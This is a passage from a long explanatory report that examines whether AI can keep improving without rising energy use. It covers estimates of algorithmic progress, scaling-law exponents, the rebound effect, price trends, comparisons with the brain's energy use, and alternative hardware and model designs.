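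Caching saves work by storing intermediate results, so a model processes each token only once. Without a cache, a model that writes 1,000 tokens would process its first token 1,000 times, its second 999 times and so on, for a total of about 500,000 steps. Providers can also keep the results for a long document that many people ask about, though storing and reading them takes some energy.

In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much computation to train. But BERT had to be trained first, so training both models took 103% as much computation as training BERT alone. Distillation greatly reduces the computation needed to use an existing ability, but it helps less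 with reaching a new one.

Companies rarely publish how much energy each technique saves in practice. Providers charge less for cached or batched requests, but the discounts don't show how much energy is saved. The combined effect of these techniques is easier to see. The IEA, for instance, estimates that the energy needed for a given task falls at least tenfold each year. In training, Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI that took about the same computation to train and does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The comparison implies that the computation needed for a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also reports that models that run on a single consumer graphics chip now match the performance of the best models within a year.

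### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). The paper modifies the Chinchilla law by replacing the number of parameters and the amount of text with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with the calendar year. Fitting this formula to models from 2012 to 2023 shows how much less computation a later model needed to reach the same loss.

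Later estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models that took different tests on one scale of ability, and its main estimate is sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fits a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with the least training computation, and gives an estimate of 16 to 60 times a year. The Epoch AI essay lists these and other estimates and offers a guess of about 10 times a year.

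| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 |
| Epoch AI essay | All training, one author's judgement | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

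The ranges are wide mainly because companies seldom reveal how much computation they used, which leaves few models to compare. Extrapolating from so few can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training computation. If that rate continued for a year, the computation needed to reach the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

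The statistical methods avoid such extremes, but they assume, among other things, that every company has equally good algorithms at any given time. If the companies with the most computation also have the best algorithms, the methods can attribute the effect of better algorithms to computation, or the reverse. The economist Parker Whitfill calculated that correcting for this might reduce one of the estimates by a factor of up to nine.

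The choice of test also affects how much algorithms appear to have improved. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses a study of image recognition that found a 44-fold reduction in the computation needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012. A lower target would have made algorithms look less important, because early networks could reach it with a little more computation. A very high target would have made algorithms seem responsible for almost all the progress, because early networks might never have reached it. Developers who train for a particular test also raise the apparent rate of progress.

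The highest estimates measure how quickly models that need little computation match earlier ones that needed much more. Matching existing abilities is easier than reaching new ones, partly because a new model can learn from an existing model's output, and the estimates usually leave out the computation that went into the existing model. They are a fair guide to the energy needed to reproduce last year's abilities, but a lower figure is safer for the constant-energy calculation, which is about reaching new ones.

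*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points out that three sources put algorithmic progress at 3 to 4 times a year. One is the Epoch AI figure, and another is an estimate from prices that removes the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. The third is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, so the agreement is weaker evidence than three measurements would be.

### A lower curve or a steeper one

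Improvements affect the scaling law in different ways. A method that doubles the efficiency of every training run, whatever its size, lowers the constant in front of the power law, called the prefactor, but does not change the exponent α. The curve moves down on a logarithmic graph but keeps its slope.

Each improvement of this kind gives a one-time gain. With an exponent of 0.178, each further halving of the reducible loss takes 49 times as much effective compute, so developers would need a new 49-fold efficiency gain every time to keep energy use constant. No single source can supply such gains indefinitely. Precision cannot fall below one bit per number. Training clusters achieve about 45% to 55% of their chips' top speed, according to a figure that Litowitz and colleagues cite, so better scheduling can at most roughly double their output.

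A steeper curve reduces the multiplier. If a new design raised α to 0.25, for example, the multiplier would fall from 49 to 16. Diminishing returns would remain, but developers would need smaller efficiency gains to offset them.

Over any fixed period, though, lowering the curve can help as much as making it steeper. Coveney and Succi themselves stress that real computations have a finite size, so a good method needs a small prefactor as well as a large exponent.

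Gundlach and colleagues tested which kind of improvement developers have found. They trained small versions of the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and of the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to bring the reducible loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The Transformer's curve is therefore steeper. The figures imply an exponent of about 0.07 for the LSTM, so halving its reducible loss would take roughly 30,000 times the computation, compared with 1,700 times for the Transformer.

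They then undid four improvements that researchers had made to the Transformer since 2017. The older version was less efficient, but its curve had almost the same slope. At small scale, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, well below the 21.7 times obtained by multiplying the separate gains. Multiplying the savings reported for different techniques can therefore greatly overstate the total.

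### Gains that need more computation

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the 2023 level on the long-run trend in training computation for notable models. At that level, the total efficiency gain since 2012 was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain came from the move from LSTMs to Transformers and the Chinchilla team's better balance between parameters and training text. Both changes save more computation in larger training runs. Much of the apparently steady flow of new algorithms may therefore have been the growing benefit of these two older changes as developers used more computation.

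This affects the constant-energy calculation in two ways. First, part of the threefold gain may be counted twice, because the exponents in the table come from Transformers and already include the benefit of the steeper curve. Only improvements on the current design should count as additional gains, and measured that way, the yearly gain can be zero. As training runs grow, a mixture-of-experts Transformer appears to become 63% more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, but it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer.

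Without the two large changes, the rate is much lower. The remaining improvements in the extrapolation multiply to 2.6-fold in eleven years. Adding the rough estimates that Gundlach and colleagues quote for better data (up to threefold) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.7-fold) raises that to about 13-fold, or 1.26-fold a year. Combined with more efficient chips, that rate would halve the reducible loss at constant energy in 7.4 years with an exponent of 0.178 and in 14 years with 0.093. This case is pessimistic because it assumes nobody finds another change as large as the Transformer.

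Freezing energy use would also slow the gains that depend on scale. Computation would grow 1.34-fold a year instead of about fourfold, and the apparent 63% annual gain over LSTMs would shrink to roughly 11%. New methods might also be harder to find. An improvement that helps only large models shows little benefit in a small experiment, and one of GPT-4.5's developers has said that other improvements look good in small experiments but fail in large ones.

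The evidence for all this is limited, as Epoch AI's essay points out. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and extended the trend to about 10²³, a range over which a small error in either slope makes a large difference. They included methods only up to 2023, which left out reinforcement learning on long reasoning, and they did not test data selection. The essay suggests that much of the recent progress comes from better data, because models kept improving during a year in which training computation grew little. If so, a developer with a constant energy supply would lose less than the pessimistic case suggests.

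Such gains are not guaranteed to continue, judging by older fields of computing. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) traces families of algorithms for standard problems over several decades. In the 1970s, researchers discovered 23 new families and improved 34% of the earlier ones. Both rates later fell, possibly because some algorithms had reached their theoretical best or researchers had already found the easy improvements. Language models are much younger, though, and nobody has proved how little computation they need.

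### The rebound effect

Even large efficiency gains reduce total energy use only if people do not respond by doing enough more to cancel the savings. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that England burned far more coal after James Watt's efficient steam engine made coal worth using in industries that had never used it before. Economists call this increase in use the rebound effect. A partial rebound offsets some of the saving, and a rebound of more than 100% raises total energy use.

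Suppose the energy and price of a task both fall by a factor of p, and the number of tasks rises by a factor of p^ε. Total energy then changes by a factor of p^(ε−1), so it falls if ε is below 1 and rises if ε is above 1. Litowitz and colleagues believe ε is above 1 for AI, because each tenfold fall in cost opens up more than ten times as many uses. Their example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a leading model in January 2025 at about a tenth of the usual price. They say demand exploded, but they do not measure how much of the growth came from the lower price.

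The totals are consistent with their view. If the energy per task fell tenfold in 2025 while AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity, as the IEA reports, those centres did about 15 times as much work of the same kind. If prices fell at the same rate, ε is about 1.2. But this assumes that falling prices caused all the growth, when some of it came from better models, new products and investors' money.

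Training shows the same pattern. If developers had kept the performance of their leading clusters constant, better efficiency would have cut the clusters' power needs by about 25% a year. Instead, those needs doubled every year. The models also use more computation per task. According to Ord, the leading models' parameter counts grew 4,000-fold over seven years, and the number of tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold. Computation per task would have grown about 17-fold a year if every parameter worked on every token, but the true figure is lower because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. The tasks also changed, from work that takes a person seconds to work that takes hours.

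### What has happened to prices

Prices can show whether the same ability is getting cheaper, but they are an imperfect guide to energy use. Litowitz and colleagues cite evidence that the price per token of a model with a given test score fell a thousandfold between 2021 and 2024. Of the six causes they list, better chips, lower precision, better software and smaller models save energy. They credit the other two, improved training techniques and competition, only with lowering the price.

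*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance fell almost 32-fold a year for the most capable models but only 1.7-fold for the least capable. The slower rate is close to estimates of how fast AI's energy efficiency improves. On some tests, a significant part of the apparent progress came from using more expensive models, so the price of a given level of performance can fall while the cost of the best result rises.

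The price of a completed task is harder to measure, because newer models often write many more tokens before they answer. In September 2026, Epoch AI compared different models and lengths of reasoning, and estimated that the lowest price of reaching a given level of performance was falling 13-fold a year.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates, from 21,024 list prices across the wider market, that the price per token adjusted for model ability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% range of roughly 10% to 59%. All of the fall came from new models that were more capable than older ones at a similar price, and the adjusted price did not fall between January and July 2026.

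Two of Zhu's three price series for completed tasks rise and one falls, but the uncertainty is too large to establish the direction of any of them. He had to use token counts measured in the summer of 2026 for all earlier months, and his data include only 14 of the 87 models behind the 13-fold estimate. His results therefore neither confirm nor refute that estimate.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how long a task models can complete on budgets ranging from a quarter to a thirty-second of what a person would cost. Even under tight limits, the length of task that models could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every three months, so recent progress does not come only from spending more on each task. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, Epoch AI responds similarly to Ord's concern about the cost of long reasoning. It argues that although each use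 costs money, the cost of any given ability falls so fast that the burden may not last.

### Whether rebound is unavoidable

Physics doesn't force a company to use an efficiency gain for more computation. A developer could instead run the same service on less electricity, or improve its models using the same amount, as in the calculation at the start of this section. Governments could also tax electricity or cap how much power a data centre can use.

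A shortage of power would have a similar effect. If a site can get only one gigawatt, more efficient chips let it do more work but cannot make it draw more than that. Rebound there can use up the whole saving, but no more. The supply problems described earlier therefore limit rebound as well as scaling.

The critics can answer that companies have so far chosen to grow. A company that held its energy use constant while its rivals doubled theirs would fall behind, at least for a while, and electricity is too small a part of the cost of AI to discourage growth. Premise 5 correctly describes what the industry has done, because efficiency gains have not kept pace with the demand for computation. But it is wrong if it means that models cannot improve without using more energy each year. They can improve for as long as efficiency keeps rising, though the rate of improvement is uncertain by a factor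 of at least five.

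## Other hardware and other model designs

Conventional chips could become perhaps 200 times more efficient, and nobody knows how long the gains from better algorithms will last. People who expect larger savings often point to the human brain, which can reason while using only about 20 watts. They argue that other hardware or other kinds of model should be able to come much closer to that than today's data centres do.

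### One brain against a data centre

Coveney and Succi write that language models use about a hundred million times more power than a brain, even though the models have far fewer parameters than the brain has connections. They compare gigawatts with the brain's 20 watts, and the ratio is correct for a two-gigawatt site. But a site of that size can serve many millions of people, and a hundred million brains also use two gigawatts.

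Comparing the energy per unit of work is fairer. *More than MACs* (2025) calculates that a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word, since people talk at about 200 words a minute. That figure includes the energy the brain uses for seeing, hearing and running the body, which a person cannot switch off. Language models on Nvidia's H100 and B100 chips use less than 6 joules per word.

A model loses its energy advantage over the brain when it reasons at length. Litowitz and colleagues' mid-range estimate is 1.8 joules per token, so the 6 joules the brain uses per word are enough for about three tokens. A model that writes 20 tokens of hidden reasoning for each word of its answer uses about six times as much energy as the brain.

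*TokWatt* (2026), a database of energy estimates, covers whole tasks. The last column below shows how long a brain could run on the same energy.

| Task | Energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Equivalent brain time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16 to 0.99 | 1 minute |
| Chat over a long document | 2.9 | 2.5 to 6.0 | 9 minutes |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1 to 34 | 14 minutes |
| One task given to an AI agent | 150 | 60 to 290 | 7.5 hours |

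Most people need more than a minute to write a short answer, so the model probably uses less energy than a person's brain for that task. The agent uses less energy than the brain on work that would take a person two days, but over seven times as much on work that would take an hour. The agent figure comes from a single estimate. For reasoning, *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) gives a lower figure than the table. On Nvidia's B200 chips, with each model at its most efficient settings, solving a problem took 4,625 joules on average. That is about as much energy as a brain uses in four minutes, and 25 times as much as a conversational reply takes.

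Counting only the brain's energy use favours people, because a brain needs a body, and the two together use about 100 watts. *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, a 2024 comparison, finds that AI systems emit 130 to 1,500 times less carbon dioxide per page than human writers. But a writer who uses a chatbot still eats and heats a home, so using it does not remove the writer's own emissions. The comparison also leaves out the rebound effect.

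### What it takes to train a brain

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks a fair comparison of the energy used by AI and humans should include the energy humans need to learn. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, according to Fortune (2026), citing 20 years of food and the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived.

The energy gap between people and language models remains even if childhood counts as training. A person using 100 watts for twenty years consumes 17.5 megawatt-hours, so training Grok 4 took as much energy as about 18,000 people use while growing up. But a company can copy a trained model, while every child has to learn from the beginning. Divided among a billion users, the 310 gigawatt-hours used to train Grok 4 would come to 310 watt-hours each, about as much as 900 short answers use.

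Altman counts the energy used by evolution only on the human side. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they benefit from human evolution and culture too. The comparison should include that energy on both sides or on neither.

The brain's clearest advantage is that it learns from far fewer words. Agoston (2024), in *Of artificial intelligence, machine learning, and the human brain*, cites an estimate that a child learns to speak from 3,000 times fewer words than a network trained on 3 billion, or about a million words. Some recent models train on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 7.5 trillion words. Even if a child needed 100 million words, the gap would be 75,000-fold. Part of the gap exists because models learn much more than a child does, including dozens of languages, tax law and organic chemistry. Children also learn by seeing, touching and trying things out. But the gap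 is so large that today's training methods are unlikely to be the best possible.

The brain's efficiency as hardware is less certain. Sharma cites estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. The low end counts only signals across the connections between cells, and the high end adds slower processes inside and around the cells. At 20 watts, that is 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, or 50 to 5,000 times his figure for current AI systems. The top of the range is close to the ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimated for conventional chips using 4-bit numbers. So the brain is good evidence that hardware can improve a great deal, but not that the improvement requires an unconventional chip.

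### Chips that compute differently

Analogue in-memory chips avoid the energy that conventional chips use to move parameters from memory to processor. They store each parameter as the electrical conductance of a tiny device and compute with it there. Applying a voltage to the device produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, which performs the multiplication. Joining the wires from several devices adds their currents.

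In 2023, IBM researchers ran speech recognition on analogue chips of this kind and measured up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule. That is about nine times the H100's peak with 16-bit numbers, though the analogue arithmetic is less precise. A German team has designed "gain cells" that would run attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones, in the same way. According to Nautilus' *How to Tame AI's Voracious Appetite for Energy*, the team estimates that this would cut the energy used for attention by a factor of about 10,000. The rest of the model would use as much energy as before, so if attention took half of the total, the saving could not exceed half.

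Coveney and Highfield recommend analogue computers partly for their accuracy. They argue that digital computers round every number, and that a model with more parameters than there are 32-bit numbers must give many parameters the same value, which makes them redundant. But two parameters with the same value can have different effects in different parts of a model. Developers already run useful models with 4-bit parameters, which have only 16 possible values. Analogue circuits are also noisy, so using them to save energy usually means losing precision.

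Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain more closely. Their artificial neurons send brief pulses, called spikes, and use little energy between them. University at Buffalo's *How can AI be more energy efficient?* (2025) describes work on imitating how the brain stores and processes information, and states that researchers do not need to copy the whole brain. In 2025, a team adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Intel's neuromorphic chip Loihi 2. In preliminary tests, the adapted model used about half as much energy as a transformer on a small conventional graphics chip.

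IBM's NorthPole is a digital chip with a brain-inspired layout that keeps its memory next to its arithmetic circuits. It doesn't use spikes. In 2024, IBM ran a language model with 3 billion parameters on 16 of these chips, and claims they were about 73 times as energy-efficient as the fastest-responding graphics chip it tested. But graphics chips are least efficient when they have to respond very quickly, because they can't process many users' requests together. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) list combining spikes with large general-purpose models as an open challenge. Neuromorphic chips are still far from mainstream use.

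Photonic chips calculate with light, which can carry many signals at once without charging a wire. In 2025, Lightmatter described a photonic processor that ran BERT, an early language model. By the company's figures, it performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per joule. That is below the H100's peak of 1.4 trillion per joule, so the processor showed that the method works but not that it saves energy. Ajay Joshi of Boston University told Nautilus that he hopes data centres will have a practical photonic solution in ten years.

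Probabilistic chips, also called thermodynamic chips, use the random electrical noise that other chips suppress. Their circuits flip between 0 and 1 by themselves, and the program sets how often each value comes up. The chips can therefore produce random samples with little energy, but this suits models built around sampling better than it suits transformers. *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (2026) estimates that such a system could generate simple images with about one ten-thousandth of the energy a graphics chip uses. The estimate comes from a simulated system and does not cover language.

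Reversible chips would recover the electric charge that conventional chips throw away at each switch. To do this, they have to change the voltage gradually. If R is a wire's resistance, C its capacitance and V the voltage, a slow change that takes time T loses about

CV² × RC/T

Running a reversible chip ten times more slowly cuts the energy lost per operation tenfold, but the owner needs ten times as many chips to do the same work in the same time. The start-up Vaire Computing has built test circuits that recover some of their energy. Nobody has published results from a language model running on a reversible chip.

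The American company Cerebras already sells a less radical alternative, a chip the size of a dinner plate, so that data rarely has to travel between chips. Rakesh Kumar of the University of Illinois told Nautilus that these chips use 143 times less electricity for communication than comparable graphics chips, though communication is only part of their total electricity use.

### Models trained to tolerate faults

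Analogue, photonic and probabilistic chips all save energy partly by tolerating errors, and ordinary digital chips could too. Halving the voltage cuts a logic gate's switching energy to a quarter, but the gate then makes more errors. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (McCourt, Fiete and Chuang, 2026) tested whether language models can learn to work despite such errors.

One low-voltage chip design, tested in simulation, detects its own errors but relies on the model to tolerate them. The chip checks its arithmetic with remainders. For example, 12 and 15 leave remainders of 5 and 1 when divided by 7, so their product, 180, should leave a remainder of 5 × 1 = 5. If a fault turned 180 into 181, the remainder would be 6 and the chip would detect the error. It would then discard the last four multiplications and continue. In a 12-bit example, carrying the remainders adds only a few percent to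 the circuitry, whereas correcting the errors in hardware could require more circuitry than the arithmetic itself.

McCourt and colleagues used 40,000 hours of graphics-chip time to train thousands of models on web text, in 16 sizes from 7.9 million to 930 million parameters. They simulated hardware faults in which any given block of four multiplications had a zero to 20% chance of being lost. The faults changed at every training step, so a model could not learn to avoid particular broken parts. The simulation applied faults only to the large matrix multiplications, which make up more than 99% of the operations in a big model, and assumed that everything else ran on reliable hardware.

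Models trained without faults broke down when run with faults. At high enough fault rates, more training data made these models worse. One likely reason is that ordinary models rely heavily on a few unusually large parameters, and an error in just one of them can ruin the output. Models trained with faults lost almost no capacity until the fault rate exceeded the rate used in training.

McCourt and colleagues asked how large a fault-free model would have to be to match each faulty one. If a faulty model with 900 million parameters performed like a fault-free one with 300 million, it would retain a third of its capacity. As models grew, the retained share fell until they reached a critical size, then began to rise. The share should have kept falling towards zero if the models had stored several copies of everything to compensate for faults. The rise suggests that their method was more like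 the efficient error-correcting codes used in telecommunications, where the extra information needed stays a fixed proportion of the whole.

The scaling law also changed. In an ordinary model, the part of the loss that depends on size follows a straight line on logarithmic axes. With faults, the line bends:

ln(loss from limited size) = a₀ − a₁n − a₂n²

Here n is the logarithm of the parameter count relative to a fixed reference size. The last term makes the loss fall faster as models grow, which lets faulty models catch up with fault-free ones. In the range tested, faulty models do not reach a lower loss than fault-free models of the same size.

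Training a model to tolerate faults requires more text, because the loss falls more slowly with data as the fault rate rises. If the data exponent dropped by 5%, an invented figure, the ratio of text needed with faults to text needed without them would grow by a factor of 1,000^0.05, or about 1.4, for every thousandfold increase in training text. A developer would spend the extra energy once, during training, and could recover it if each answer then used less energy.

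McCourt and colleagues conjecture that, below some fault rate, models of any size would keep at least a fixed share of their capacity. Their experiments cannot settle this because the models' losses were still far above the irreducible loss, which the analysis held at the same value for every fault rate. If faults raised the irreducible loss slightly, say from 1.55 to 1.60, a faulty model of any size could do no better than a fault-free model with a loss of 1.60, and the share of capacity it kept would shrink towards zero as it grew. A better test would take about 10²⁶ FLOP, which is too much for a university but only a fifth of the computation used to train Grok 4.

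Nobody has measured the energy saving either. McCourt and colleagues think future hardware could be orders of magnitude more efficient than today's, but low-voltage arithmetic alone would not achieve that. In the earlier example of a model with 100 billion parameters and 100 users, each token takes 0.03 joules for arithmetic and 0.08 joules for reading parameters from memory. Cutting the arithmetic energy to a quarter would lower the total by only about a fifth. Larger savings would also require reducing the energy used for memory access.

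### Whether a new design can change the exponent

A new model design, unlike a new chip, could in principle make the scaling curve steeper. Theorists disagree about how much steeper it could get.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the exponent for training data from two properties of text. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as they get further apart. The other is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the model sees more context. With more data, a model can detect weaker correlations and so make use of longer contexts. If correlations fade as distance^(−b) and the benefit of longer context shrinks as length^(−c), the data exponent is

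c ÷ 2b

The prediction matched the measured curves for two styles of transformer trained on simple stories and on Wikipedia text, with no constants adjusted to fit. If it holds more widely, a new design trained on the same text may have the same exponent unless it learns in a different way. The MIT group discussed earlier proposed nearly the opposite, that the exponents come from the mathematics of the models and that the data mainly affects the constants. Neither side has tested its theory on the largest models.

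*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) predicts a best possible data exponent of 0.5, compared with measured values of 0.28 to 0.37. If developers reached 0.5 while the parameter exponent stayed at 0.348, halving the reducible loss would take about 29 times the computation instead of 49, so returns would still diminish, but more slowly.

### World models

A world model predicts how a situation will change, including what will happen if someone acts on it. Succi and colleagues call physics-aware world models "way more promising" than further scaling.

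They give no scaling law for world models, and the paper they cite in support tests existing AI models. Coveney and Highfield describe the same test. Researchers trained a model on the orbits of planets, and it predicted them well, but when they adapted it to related physics problems, it relied on shortcuts and failed to apply Newton's law of gravity. This is good evidence that the model has a weakness, but not that another design would overcome it using less energy.

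Building known physics into a model can help it learn from less data. For example, a pendulum model with conservation of energy built in does not have to learn that rule from data. This is useful in engineering and science, where people know the equations, but no comparable equations describe what makes a contract clear or a joke funny.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, wants models to learn the rules from observation. His design, called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, hides part of a video and predicts a compressed description of the missing part instead of every pixel. It can therefore ignore unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. By contrast, training penalizes a language model for every unpredictable word.

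Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), a large test of the idea, has 1.2 billion parameters and trained on over a million hours of video. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories it had not seen. The small amount of robot data is encouraging, but the initial video training was vast. No published comparison shows that world models have a better exponent or prefactor than transformers on language tasks.

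### Looking facts up

Retrieval is a better-tested alternative. A program searches an external store for relevant passages and gives them to the model, which then needs to hold fewer facts in its parameters. DeepMind's RETRO, published in 2021, had about 7 billion parameters and a store of 2 trillion tokens. It predicted a standard collection of text about as well as GPT-3, which has 25 times as many parameters.

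*Pretraining with Hierarchical Memories*, a 2025 paper from Apple, describes language models that keep rarely needed knowledge in a separate bank of parameters. For each question, a model with 160 million parameters fetches another 18 million from a bank of 4.6 billion. It performs about as well as an ordinary model more than twice its size. This design improves the prefactor of the scaling law but has not been shown to change the exponent.

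Retrieval can do more than that for rare facts. As described earlier, each time a model stores ten times as many facts, it needs about ten times the parameters but answers only about 16% more of people's questions. An external store needs only more disk space to hold the extra facts. At 100 bytes each, the 15 billion facts in Wikidata would take up 1.5 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. The model does not have to process the whole store to answer a question.

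A model that uses retrieval still has to read the text it retrieves. *TokWatt* reports that chatting about a long document takes over eight times as much energy as giving a short answer, so retrieving too much text can cancel the energy saving. Retrieval also cannot supply reasoning that nobody has written down.

### Combining models with rules and programs

Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network with software that follows explicit rules, such as a calculator, a proof checker or a database. The simplest benefit is that this software can do some of the work with less computation. An ordinary processor multiplies two large numbers in a few operations, while a language model may need around a trillion operations per token.

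Coveney and Succi suggest a version of this idea in which language models "hallucinate" possible solutions and other software tests them. They give DeepMind's AlphaEvolve as an example. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose changes to a program, runs each version, and builds on the ones that score best. In 2025, DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. DeepMind also reported that it had sped up a calculation used to train Gemini, which shortened the training by 1%.

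AlphaEvolve produced small prefactor gains in the systems it improved. Nobody has fitted a scaling law showing that neurosymbolic systems in general have a better exponent than language models. These systems have succeeded mostly in mathematics, programming and similar fields, where a program can check whether an answer is good.

### Alternatives to the transformer

Transformers need much more computation for long texts because doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons that attention makes. The older LSTM design avoids this by keeping a running summary of fixed size. Its successor, xLSTM, uses about half as much energy as a transformer on texts of around 8,000 words, according to Günter Klambauer, who is helping the start-up NXAI develop it.

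Gundlach and colleagues found that the original LSTM had a flatter scaling curve than the transformer, so the new version, xLSTM, needed testing at larger sizes. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), written by xLSTM's developers, covers models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters. For the same training computation, xLSTM reached a lower loss than comparable transformers, and its advantage grew with the length of the text. This is a better prefactor but does not establish a better exponent, and nobody has published a comparison at the size of today's leading models.

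A summary of fixed size has to leave out details, so some developers mix the two designs. In *Kimi Linear* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, most layers use a form of attention that needs less computation, and the rest compare each token with all the earlier ones. The largest version has 48 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time. Moonshot estimates that the design gets about 16% more out of the same training computation than the company's usual attention does. The saving is larger when the model writes long texts, because it has less stored context to read.

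A company may not need a large language model for narrow tasks. A UNESCO study described in Nautilus found that small models built for one task, such as summarising or translating, used over 90% less energy than Meta's Llama 3.1 on the same job. Using small models reduces how often people need the large model, but it does not improve the large model's scaling curve. Wolfgang Maaß of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence told Nautilus that companies have invested so much in transformers that switching would be costly. A new design therefore has to offer more than a small saving.

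### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* gives a reason to doubt many of these alternatives. For decades, he wrote, researchers had tried to build human knowledge into chess programs, speech recognition and computer vision. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation, mainly search and learning, eventually did better. On this view, a world model with hand-written physics or a system with hand-written rules may do well for a few years, until a larger general model does better.

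The history supports Sutton, and the transformer fits the pattern. It has less built-in structure for reading text in order than the LSTM it replaced, and its advantage grew with computation. But his argument depends on computation continuing to get much cheaper. If energy limits how much computation developers can use, a design that needs less of it has an advantage that hardware progress may not erase so quickly.

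His argument also applies to some alternatives more than others. Using more efficient chips doesn't build human knowledge into a model. LeCun's world models are meant to learn from data, and a general model can learn when to search a database or call a calculator. The argument is strongest against Succi and colleagues' preference for physics-aware models, at least for tasks such as writing and conversation, where nobody has equations to build in.

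Using computation to search for efficiency can itself be a general method. AlphaEvolve found its savings by trying many programs and keeping the best, and researchers can search for chip layouts and model designs in much the same way. The search uses energy, but a successful result can save energy every time someone uses the model. The lesson of Sutton's examples is that computation should do more of the searching, and that search can be for better answers or for ways to reach them with less energy.
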